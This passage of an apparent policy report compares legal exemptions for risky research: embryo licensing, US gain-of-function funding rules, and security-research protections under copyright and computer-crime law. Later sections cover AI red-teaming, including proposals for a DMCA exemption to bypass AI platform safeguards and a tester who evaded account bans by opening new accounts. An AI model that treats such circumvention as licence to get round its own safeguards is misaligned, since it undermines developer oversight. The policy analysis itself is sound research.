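Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI. A ban on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing is easy to apply, but it will miss equally capable models once developers find a way to train them with less.

### Did the strict licence earn public trust?

In a 2006 policy paper, the UK government concluded that the 1990 Act had let science and medicine "flourish within agreed parameters" and had promoted public confidence. The government was judging a law that its own department oversaw, and its policy paper is weak evidence of public confidence.

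The change in Parliament is better evidence. In 1990, five years after MPs backed a ban by a large majority, the House of Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The licence and the 14-day limit gave undecided MPs a compromise they could defend to voters. But scientists and patients had also campaigned hard, and days before the vote doctors had announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. The votes cannot show which of these mattered most.

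In a 2023 public dialogue, participants spent 15 hours on embryo research, including meetings with scientists and ethicists. BBC Science Focus reports that most supported extending or otherwise changing the 14-day rule as long as regulation stayed robust. They also wanted rules for embryo models. This suggests that regulation makes people more willing to accept research, though the scientists who commissioned the dialogue wanted to study embryos. According to the Babraham Institute (2023), participants also noted that a change could leave Britain with different rules from other countries.

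The licence left room for research. Parliament widened the permitted aims in 2001, and the HFEA approved gene editing in 2016. Germany, by contrast, banned almost all embryo research in 1990. Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, calls the British system "strict yet permissive" in PoliticsHome, but warns that the ageing Act could become a barrier to innovation.

For most of the 14-day limit's history, scientists could not grow embryos for longer than that anyway, so the limit did not hold back their research. The licence requirement meant paperwork and delay from the start, and a project could fail the necessity test. The limit began to hold back research only after 2016, and within eight years the regulator was recommending that Parliament relax it.

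## Dangerous pathogens: when the research is itself the hazard

In 2011 two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether bird flu could start a human pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, supported both groups. Critics objected to the experiments because such a virus might kill a great many people if it escaped, though few people doubted that the scientists were genuine or that their question was important.

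Gain-of-function research gives an organism an ability it lacked. Much of it is harmless, but some of it makes a germ deadlier or easier to catch.

Most of the exemptions in earlier sections depend on telling real research from pretence. If Japan's whaling programme had been excellent science, for example, the treaty's exemption would have worked as its drafters intended. Research on dangerous pathogens is different because even an excellent experiment can start an epidemic. A regulator who is sure of the scientist's good faith still has to decide whether to allow the work.

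Research on dangerous pathogens can cause harm by accident. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in a building where scientists were studying the virus. She was the last person known to have died of the disease, a year after the last natural case. Even without a leak, publishing the research can cause harm, because a paper may help someone else make the germ on purpose. *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a set of 2023 comments from the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes 15 journals, argues that reviewers should flag high-risk work well before it reaches a journal.

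Small risks also add up across projects. Suppose ten laboratories each have a one in 1,000 chance of releasing a dangerous virus in any year. A reviewer looking at one laboratory for one year might reasonably accept that risk. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one of the ten laboratories releases a virus is about 18%.

### What the criminal law checks

Three layers of US law apply to dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the research. The oldest is the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, which became law in 1990. It put the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on biological weapons into domestic law and stated that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful research.

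In October 2001, weeks after someone began posting anthrax spores to journalists and senators, Congress added a second offence. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to knowingly possess a germ or toxin "of a type or in a quantity" not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused planned to make a weapon, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

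"Bona fide" means in good faith, and the statute does not define it further. One passage of the 2001 amendment left out the comma after "protective" in the phrase "protective bona fide research", which a court could have read as covering only defensive work. Congress added the comma in June 2002.

The wording works well against someone who keeps a deadly toxin in a garage and has no experiment that requires it. It does little about the ferret studies, because a flu laboratory has an obvious reason to hold flu viruses in amounts that suit its experiments. The offence depends on whether the possession has a research purpose, so a jury would have no reason to decide whether the knowledge was worth the danger.

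The health and agriculture departments keep lists of "select agents", germs and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops, and laboratories must register to hold them. Anyone who knowingly has a select agent without registering, or passes one to a person they have reason to believe is unregistered, can go to prison for up to five years. Some people may not possess listed human pathogens at all, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. These rules restrict who can hold select agents and where, but a registered scientist can still plan a reckless experiment.

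The select agent rules require officials to judge the experiment as well as the experimenter in a few cases, called restricted experiments. For example, a registered laboratory needs approval before it makes a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Officials can refuse or set conditions. The requirement covers only listed agents and a short list of experiments, which did not include making a flu virus spread more easily.

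Smallpox has the strictest rule. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to produce, possess or use the virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The only exception is for work by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or under the Secretary's authority, so good-faith research is not otherwise exempt. One of the world's two official stocks is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which is part of the Secretary's department, so the department authorizes its own research. A World Health Organization committee provides some outside scrutiny by reviewing research on the virus.

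### Five definitions in twelve years

The government has mostly tried to control gain-of-function research by refusing to fund it. Each attempt has required officials to define the risky work, and they have changed the definition repeatedly since 2014.

| Rule | Research covered | Who decides first whether a project is covered | What happens to covered projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to catch | Funding agencies | Funding stops, with some exceptions |
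| 2017 framework | Work likely to create or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" | Staff of the funding agency | A health department committee advises and the agency decides |
| 2024 policy | Similar pandemic work, plus certain kinds of experiment on listed agents | The researcher, then the institution and the agency | The institution or the department reviews them |
| May 2025 order | Work on disease-causing agents that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Funding agencies, which ask researchers to identify their own projects | Funding stops |
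| July 2026 policy | The same, plus work with a "substantial risk" of those outcomes | The researcher, then the institution and the agency | Funding stops, but borderline projects can go to a national review body |

The pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had let ten of them resume under exceptions.

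HHS, the federal health department, lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a committee to review projects before the department funded them. The new framework covered only germs that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness, and that scientists had made deadlier or easier to catch. It left out vaccine development and the monitoring of natural outbreaks.

The committee reviewed a project only if staff at the agency that wanted to fund it referred it. They referred three projects in the framework's first four years. Two of these came from Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the committee let both go ahead. HHS did not publish the committee members' names or the reasons for their decisions.

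Three projects might have been the right number, because few scientists try to enhance pandemic viruses. But the public could not check, because nobody outside the agencies saw the projects that staff decided not to refer. GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the framework in January 2023. It found that staff had to refer a project if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use such a pathogen, but there was no agreed standard for that phrase, so they could interpret it as they liked. GAO recommended that HHS write one.

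That same month, the department's inspector general published an audit about EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses, partly in Wuhan, China. NIH had decided that this work fell outside the framework and never referred it to the committee. The inspector general did not judge whether that decision was correct but found that NIH had missed opportunities to monitor the research. NIH had asked EcoHealth to report any unexpected growth in its viruses, so NIH staff had evidently seen some risk in a project they considered exempt.

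The two audits identified different weaknesses. Better drafting could fix the one GAO found, and the 2024 policy did this by defining a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood". The EcoHealth case would have been difficult under any wording, because the agency that chose to fund the research also judged whether it was dangerous enough to need outside review.

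The 2024 policy barely took effect. In March 2025, COGR, which represents research universities, joined microbiologists and biosafety officers in asking NIH for a meeting about how the policy would work (COGR, 2025). On 5 May, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH relied on notices to its grant holders, including one in June 2025 on "terminating or suspending" such projects (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

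### The 2026 policy: a ban with a review at its edge

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition.

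Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it, including immunity from a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, or easier to catch or spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
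- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or large losses in farming.

Research that only "could potentially" have one of these outcomes, and could also do such serious damage, may still get funding after a review. The policy defines "potential" in almost the same words that its predecessor used for "reasonably anticipated". If experts think an outcome is possible but highly unlikely, the policy doesn't cover the project. If the likelihood is non-trivial, the project needs review, and if the risk is substantial, the government won't fund it.

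The policy does not define "substantial", so it is unclear where review ends and the ban begins. Suppose a team wants to learn how a virus might change to escape a current vaccine, so that manufacturers can prepare a better one. Weakening a vaccine's protection is one of the seven outcomes. One expert might call a 5% chance of producing such a virus non-trivial, which would make the work fundable, while another might call it substantial because the virus spreads so easily, which would mean the work is banned.

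The policy's treatment of benefits is also confusing. A footnote to the definition tells readers to weigh how some research helps develop new medicines against the harm it could do, and the policy says elsewhere that it will not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But the text provides no way to approve a project that counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, however useful it is. Even the expedited review for emergencies and national security only speeds up the process for borderline projects. The policy allows "potential" dangerous research after review, yet another definition says that a borderline project's risk plan is meant to ensure that no banned research takes place, and is not a plan for allowing "potential" dangerous research either.

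### Who decides, and what mistakes cost

The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous. A university official certifies the application. If the project might be covered, a university panel of at least five people with relevant expertise analyses the risks and benefits with the researcher, and the funding agency checks the researcher's statement. If the agency is considering funding the project, it then goes to a single national body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or 30 in urgent cases.

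The policy's "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, its members include government officials, and it makes its recommendation to the agency that wants to fund the project. However, it must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report, so outsiders will learn more about its work than they did about the 2017 committee's. It can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work was not covered, which nobody outside the agencies could do under the 2017 framework.

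A researcher who realises during a project that it may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If a researcher fails to recognise the danger, the researcher or the whole university can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that false certifications could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a lie.

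These penalties reverse the incentives of 2017, when agency staff had little reason to refer a project they wanted to fund. A scientist who does not report a borderline project now risks losing years of funding, while reporting it risks a few months' delay. Many scientists will probably report too much or choose a safer topic. The national body could then have far more than three cases to handle, most of them harmless.

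The policy also no longer relies on lists. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. A list can miss a new threat, as the chemical treaty's list missed Novichoks, but a laboratory could check one in a minute. Every institution that receives federal life sciences money must now compare all its biology projects, including plant disease research and privately funded work, with the seven outcomes.

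In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised the bird flu experiments, welcomes the broader approach because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do. He also points out that most of the seven categories appeared in a 2004 report on biological research. He reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, along with the recreation of the 1918 flu virus.

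The American Society for Microbiology objects to the policy's breadth. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the society's warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer the government to invest in safe facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that biosafety specialists have similar worries about preparing for future outbreaks.

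Both sides have a point, though they are partly arguing about different risks. Better laboratories would reduce accidents but would not stop a published result from helping someone else cause harm. NIH (2026) is already working on accidents, and in August it proposed biosafety rules for all biological hazards to replace guidelines written for genetic engineering. The society's warning about preparedness and the other side's fears are both hard to weigh. Nobody has counted the vaccines or treatments that depended on the banned kind of experiment, and nobody can observe the drugs that a policy delays or the pandemics that it prevents.

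The strictness of the U.S. Government policy depends on guidance that the agencies had to issue by 17 November 2026. The review body was due by 18 October. The policy keeps the 2025 suspension in place until both exist, so even projects it would allow after review must wait.

### Florida's ban and the Senate's proposed board

The federal policy applies only to institutions that take federal money. It encourages others to follow it, but acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new statute. Florida passed a state ban in 2023. It covers research that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, a term taken from the 2017 framework, regardless of who funds the research. The state health department can ask a court to stop a project, and the law provides no way to apply for permission.

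A ban without permits cannot be weakened by lenient permitting, and it needs no expert committee. But a scientist who is unsure whether an experiment is banned cannot get a binding answer. If an epidemic made such research urgent in Florida, the legislature would have to change the law before the work could begin. The ban also applies only within the state, so a determined laboratory could move to Georgia.

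Florida's law attracted less organised opposition than proposals for a national ban. The American Institute of Biological Sciences joined other groups in writing to Congress about two spending bills that would have cut off gain-of-function research (AIBS, 2024). In the letter, the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM and Partners Raise Concerns on Research 'Blanket Ban'*, the groups offer to help design "a robust research oversight process" that would not sacrifice scientific leadership, military readiness or public health. The signatories included Kawaoka's employer, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which has an obvious interest but also knows better than most what the ban would stop.

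U.S. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, have proposed the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would bar federal agencies from funding high-risk research unless a majority of a new Life Sciences Research Security Board approved it. The board would also set minimum safety and security measures. Its nine members would be an executive director who is a life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years.

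The board would make the final decision on whether a project is covered. It could review any proposal for federally funded life sciences research, including one that the applicant and the agency both considered safe, and it could add pathogens to the bill's list by majority vote. Applicants would have to describe their work under penalty of perjury. Under these rules, NIH could not have decided on its own that EcoHealth's research needed no outside review.

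The board would have to consider 11 factors, including whether a lower-risk method could produce the same benefits. This resembles the necessity test for human embryo research, but it is weaker because the bill makes no single factor decisive. The board could therefore approve a dangerous experiment even if a safer one would work as well.

Scientists raised several objections to the first version of the bill in 2024. In a letter to the two senators, *ASM Comments on Risky Research Review Act* (2024), the American Society for Microbiology accepted that Congress should oversee research but called for a balance between scientific progress and safety. The senators responded partly by amending the bill to add the biosafety expert, a faster route for emergencies and a definition closer to existing federal policy. In *ASM Responds to Approval of Risky Research Review Act* (2024), the society called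 the new definitions a step in the right direction. Pandora Report's *A Risky Review of Research* (2024) counted all three changes as improvements but found that the bill's faults outweighed its merits, and described the board's composition as only slightly better.

The doubts about the board's composition are reasonable. Six of the nine members would be life scientists, but the bill doesn't require any of them to have worked on infectious disease. Having worked on high-risk research would count as a potential conflict of interest, and the executive director could not have taken part in federally funded work of this kind in the previous three years. Britain's embryo authority, by contrast, reserves a minority of its seats for people close to the research.

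The workload could be a bigger problem. An agency would have to notify the board at least 30 days before every award for life sciences research, not just the risky ones. NIH alone makes many thousands of awards a year, and the board could have no more than 25 staff besides its director, so most notices would get a brief look at most. In emergencies, an agency could fund a project temporarily if the board had not answered within 15 days, so an overloaded board would let urgent projects through by default.

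Supporters think independence justifies these drawbacks. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, Redfield and Moffit (2026) argue for moving the final decision on risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. Redfield directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The small number of referrals under the 2017 framework supports their case, though it does not prove that NIH held back projects it should have referred.

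A Senate committee approved the bill on 30 July 2025, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, and the full U.S. Senate received it without amendment that September. Like the 2026 policy, the bill would apply only to federally funded research. A company using private money could run the same experiment without asking the board, as long as it obeyed criminal law and the select agent rules.

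### Designing a germ on a computer

The 2026 policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Researchers can build software and use it to design new forms of biological agents without review. The policy applies once they plan to make one of those agents in a laboratory.

This exclusion is definitional and easy to apply, because a design can't infect anyone until someone builds it. But the policy counts an "information hazard" among the serious consequences it is meant to prevent, and a computer file containing a dangerous design would be one. The file would also be much easier to steal or copy than a frozen virus. The White House plans to convene a group on work that combines AI and biology, but the group's only stated task is to monitor that work.

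Some AI safety tests, like the ferret experiments, create a hazard in order to study it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, made gpt-oss more dangerous to measure how dangerous it could be. They acted in good faith, but that would not have prevented harm if someone had stolen the model. AI tests have already harmed outsiders by accident. A regulator deciding whether to permit such a test would need to know how the developer will contain the model, who will see the results, and whether the developer could learn the same thing from a weaker version.

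## Security research: legal protection without a permit

Security researchers try to find flaws in software before criminals do. Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera to check whether strangers could watch through it. The maker has encrypted the camera's software, so she must break the encryption to read the code. US copyright law generally forbids that, but an exemption protects good-faith security research. She doesn't need a permit to use the exemption, so she may learn that she misread its definition of good-faith research only when somebody sues her.

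### Why copyright law covers a locked camera

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, largely to stop people copying films, music and software. Section 1201 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 12*) forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The camera's code is copyrighted and encryption controls access to it, so the ban applies even though the researcher owns the camera and doesn't want to pirate the code. The copyright owner can claim up to $2,500 for each act, and someone who breaks the ban wilfully and for financial gain can go to prison.

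The law separately bans making or supplying tools for getting past such locks, and these bans cover more kinds of lock than the ban on getting past them. If a lock prevents copying but doesn't control access, the law bans dealing in tools to break it but not breaking it, according to the Copyright Alliance, a group representing rights holders.

### Built-in exemptions that few could use

Legislators worried that the ban could "chill legitimate research" into encryption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. So they wrote several permanent exemptions into the Act. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) lists them, including section 1201(g) for encryption research and section 1201(j) for security testing.

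Section 1201(g) protects people who study encryption itself. They must have obtained the encrypted work lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first, and their research must require breaking the encryption. A court also considers whether they have suitable training or work in the field, and whether they told the copyright owner what they found. This exemption is a poor fit for the camera researcher, who wants to know whether the camera is safe, not how good its encryption is.

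Section 1201(j) seems to fit her case better, but it requires authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer. The researcher owns the camera and can arguably authorise herself. A court would then consider whether she used her findings solely to improve the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. She might lose protection if she published them to warn other buyers of the camera. Neither exemption applies if the research breaks another law.

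These conditions left researchers unsure whether the law protected them, and a legal threat could be enough to stop them. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat its digital watermarks. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded and wrote a paper about it. In April 2001 an industry lawyer warned them that publishing it could expose them to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew it from a conference. They went to court, the industry said it had never meant to sue, and they presented the paper that August.

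### How officials widened the exemption

The Act also allows temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular kinds of work for the next three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Supporters must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses during those three years.

The early exemptions for security research were narrow. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress exempted research on certain music CDs, after Sony BMG sold discs that secretly installed software and left buyers' computers open to attack. A 2010 exemption covered research on video games for personal computers.

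The 2015 exemption was much broader but still covered only the devices it listed. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption Is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) reproduces its text, which covered consumer devices, voting machines, road vehicles, and medical implants and their monitors if no patient was using them. Researchers had to wait another 12 months to start work on anything except voting machines.

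For the 2018 rulemaking, Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to remove the list of devices. They also objected to the conditions that the work take place in a "controlled environment", break no other law, and be done solely for good-faith research. The Librarian dropped the list and the word "controlled". The 2018 text, in TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, still withheld protection from anyone who violated "any applicable law". A researcher who broke some other rule could therefore lose her protection under copyright law too. The Librarian removed that condition in 2021 but kept the word "solely".

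### "Good-faith security research", clause by clause

The Federal Register (2024) contains the current definition. The table applies each part of it to the camera.

| Wording | What it requires | What it leaves out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "lawfully acquired device or machine" | She bought the camera or received it lawfully | A stolen camera |
| "with the authorization of the owner or operator" | She needs permission to bypass locks on someone else's computer or network | The maker's servers, unless the maker agrees |
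| "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw | She has no other purpose | How far a researcher may have mixed motives |
| "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" | She tests the camera on a bench, not in a stranger's bedroom | Whether an accident shows that the design was poor |
| "used primarily to promote the security or safety" of such devices or their users | She reports the flaw or publishes a warning | Other, secondary uses of the findings |
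| Not used or kept in a way that "facilitates copyright infringement" | She doesn't help people pirate the software | How much technical detail she can safely publish |

This definition combines a purpose test with rules about where and how people do the research. It requires no degree, employer or advance notice to the maker, so a teenage hobbyist qualifies on the same terms as a professor. It creates no register of who is working on what, so the government has no direct way of knowing whether the definition encourages careless work.

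Much of the definition concerns conduct, such as how the researcher set up her test and what she did with the results, which a court can examine without deciding whether the research was good. The word "solely" is harder to apply because researchers often have more than one motive. A consultant may also hope that a dramatic discovery will bring in clients, and a scientist may hope for promotion.

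### The missing tools

The Librarian can exempt bypassing a lock but not supplying the tools to do it. The camera researcher may therefore break the encryption, but a company that sells her a program to do so takes a legal risk. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) noted that the Act seemed to ban distributing tools even for legal circumvention. The ban also covers "manufacture", which leaves some doubt about whether the researcher may write such a program for herself.

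The built-in exemptions are older and narrower, but they are more generous in this respect because they do allow some tools. A congressional committee, quoted by Digital Law Online, also took the view that the Act would not outlaw "generally available encryption testing tools", because they have a legitimate commercial purpose. That view helps the seller of a general-purpose tool more than someone who builds a program to unlock one brand of camera.

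Bishop Fox, a security firm with an interest in the matter, says that organisations that equip researchers risk lawsuits and criminal penalties under the tool ban. Apple brought such a lawsuit against Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones that researchers use to look for flaws. In December 2020 a judge ruled that Corellium's copying of Apple's software was fair use, but he let Apple's claim under the tool ban continue. The companies settled that claim in 2021, so no court decided whether Corellium's product was an illegal tool.

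### Why the AI request failed

In the 2024 rulemaking, petitioners sought an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI. They wanted to study harmful or undesirable outputs, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing content. The security exemption was a poor fit, because a model that gives racist answers doesn't necessarily have a security flaw. Most leading models also run on their developers' servers, so a tester has no "lawfully acquired device" and would need the developer's authorisation.

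The petitioners argued that section 1201 hindered this work by forbidding people to bypass safeguards on AI platforms, such as the systems that check users' accounts. Opponents replied that the proposed wording could cover unrelated products, including Blu-ray players, and that the petitioners had not explained which safeguards they needed to bypass. They also thought an exemption was premature while Congress and others were still working on AI policy.

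The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, supported an exemption copied from the one for security research, but without the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation. The NTIA thought section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research the petitioners described, although certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

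The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. The Register accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. For example, if a developer closes a tester's account because she keeps asking its model for racist jokes, an exemption from copyright law won't restore her access. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, as saying that the refusal was not a statement about the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

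The Register was right about the accounts, and her finding is mildly reassuring for AI testers because it suggests that their ordinary work doesn't break this law. But the finding doesn't bind courts, and the NTIA's doubt about certain prompts remains. If a court treated those prompts as circumvention, publishing a collection of them could count as supplying a tool, which the exemption would not have covered. The Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited" to such questions and urged Congress to address them.

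The next rulemaking has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, and the Office has grouped them into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and needs a full review. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so that exemption should continue until October 2030 if the Librarian follows the Register's advice.

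### A promise not to prosecute

The copyright exemption doesn't protect the researcher from other laws. Suppose she notices that the camera maker's website lets anyone view other customers' footage by changing a number in the web address. If she tries it to check, she may breach the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which bans accessing a computer without authorisation. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* traces much of researchers' fear of threats and lawsuits to this law and the DMCA. It gives the example of Peloton, an exercise company whose customers' private data might still be exposed if the security firm Pen Test Partners had not investigated.

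In May 2022, the US Justice Department revised its policy on charging people under the 1986 Act, which prompted Security Boulevard's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”*. Under the revised policy, federal prosecutors should not bring charges if the evidence shows good-faith research. The department's definition of such research closely follows the copyright definition but also covers online services. People who look for flaws to extort money are not acting in good faith under the policy, even if they call it research.

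This policy goes further than the copyright exemption because it can protect someone who tests another person's computer without permission. But the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. Companies can still sue under the 1986 Act, and state prosecutors can still use state laws. In October 2021, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in its page code. The newspaper had delayed the story until the state removed the data, but the governor called him a hacker and demanded a criminal investigation. A county prosecutor declined to charge him four months later. The federal policy did not exist then, and it could not have stopped the state officials if it had.

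### Portugal's list of forbidden methods

Some European countries protect security researchers by statute. In December 2025 Portugal amended its cybercrime law so that certain acts of security research are not punishable. To qualify, the researcher must be trying to find flaws that she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek any financial gain beyond her normal pay. She must do no more than she needs to find the flaw, and must report it promptly to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity centre. Once the owner fixes the flaw, she has ten days to delete any data she obtained.

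The law also rules out particular methods, including phishing, stealing passwords, installing malware and flooding a system with traffic. CDT (2017), a paper by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked whether researchers could agree on ethical "redlines" of this kind, such as not experimenting on live systems if bystanders could be affected. The group worried that lawmakers might then turn them into legal rules with unintended consequences. Portugal's list gives researchers clear limits, but it also leaves some research unprotected. For example, the law doesn't protect a researcher who sends a fake email to the camera maker's staff to find out whether it would work, unless the company consents.

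The Portuguese definition relies less on motive than the American one does, and more on things that leave records. The report to the cybersecurity centre is especially useful, since someone who has spent three months inside a hospital's network without telling anyone will struggle to claim protection. Belgium has had a similar law since 2023, which also requires researchers to report what they find and restricts when they can publish it.

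The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no defence for security research. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards. Unlike the American charging policy, a statutory defence would bind prosecutors and courts, though a researcher might not benefit from it until trial, as in *Copeland*.

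### A safe harbour for AI testers

AI testers need protection from account bans as well as lawsuits. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, reported in January 2024 that Midjourney had banned him after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened new accounts to continue the work, and the company banned those too.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

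The legal promise is easy for an honest company to make. It can work without a permit, because nobody has to decide whether a tester acted in good faith unless there is a dispute. The technical promise is harder to make, because a company that sees a stranger repeatedly asking its model to write malicious software can't tell whether the stranger is a tester or a criminal. The company has to decide at once, since by the time the purpose is clear, it may have already helped with an attack.

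Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, or giving suspended users a proper appeal. Advance approval is close to a permit, but someone other than the developer would grant it. This matters because an AI company that controls access can keep out the people most likely to embarrass it. An appeal needs no advance approval, but a tester could lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

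Companies have adopted parts of the legal promise. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, but it left the exact scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard AI safe harbour for other organisations. Those that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. Authorisation matters because computer intrusion laws mostly punish unauthorised access.

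These promises cover only the developer's own systems and legal claims. A developer can't stop a film studio from suing over a copied image or make it legal to create an image that criminal law bans. A tester who checks whether a model will produce CSAM therefore needs an exemption from Parliament or Congress, even with the developer's permission.

### Criminals who call themselves researchers

Anyone can claim to be acting in good faith, and criminals have sometimes passed for researchers. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber helped to disguise the crime as research. It paid them $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Both hackers later pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief for his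 part in the cover-up. None of the definitions above would have protected the hackers, because they used what they found to extort money.

A false claim to be doing security research is most plausible when police catch an intruder before he has stolen or damaged anything. He can say he was about to report the flaw, but this helps him only if he can explain his methods, his notes and any delay. The claim is less useful to him than a "research use only" label is to a company that sells peptides openly. Most ransomware gangs rely on staying anonymous or out of reach of the police, so they have little use for a legal exemption.

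The evidence that legal threats deter honest researchers is fairly good, though it doesn't measure how much research they prevent. Felten's team withdrew a finished paper. In a 2016 survey by a group convened by the NTIA, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Survey answers don't always predict behavior, but even if far fewer researchers were deterred, many flaws would go unreported.

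Nobody opposed renewing the security exemption in the 2024 copyright rulemaking, although rights holders and manufacturers fought several other proposals that year. If pirates had been using the exemption as cover, the film and software industries would probably have said so. Officials had widened the definition in 2018 and 2021, apparently without creating a problem that those industries thought worth raising.

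This record supports using a similar definition for research on biased or offensive AI outputs, where a dishonest tester gains little and a failed test does limited damage. It gives weaker support for letting anyone who claims good faith test whether a model can design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The camera researcher can confine her tests to a workbench, and the maker can usually fix the flaw she reports, but nobody could recall a pathogen design that leaked.

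## Testing AI models for illegal images: the UK's authorised testers

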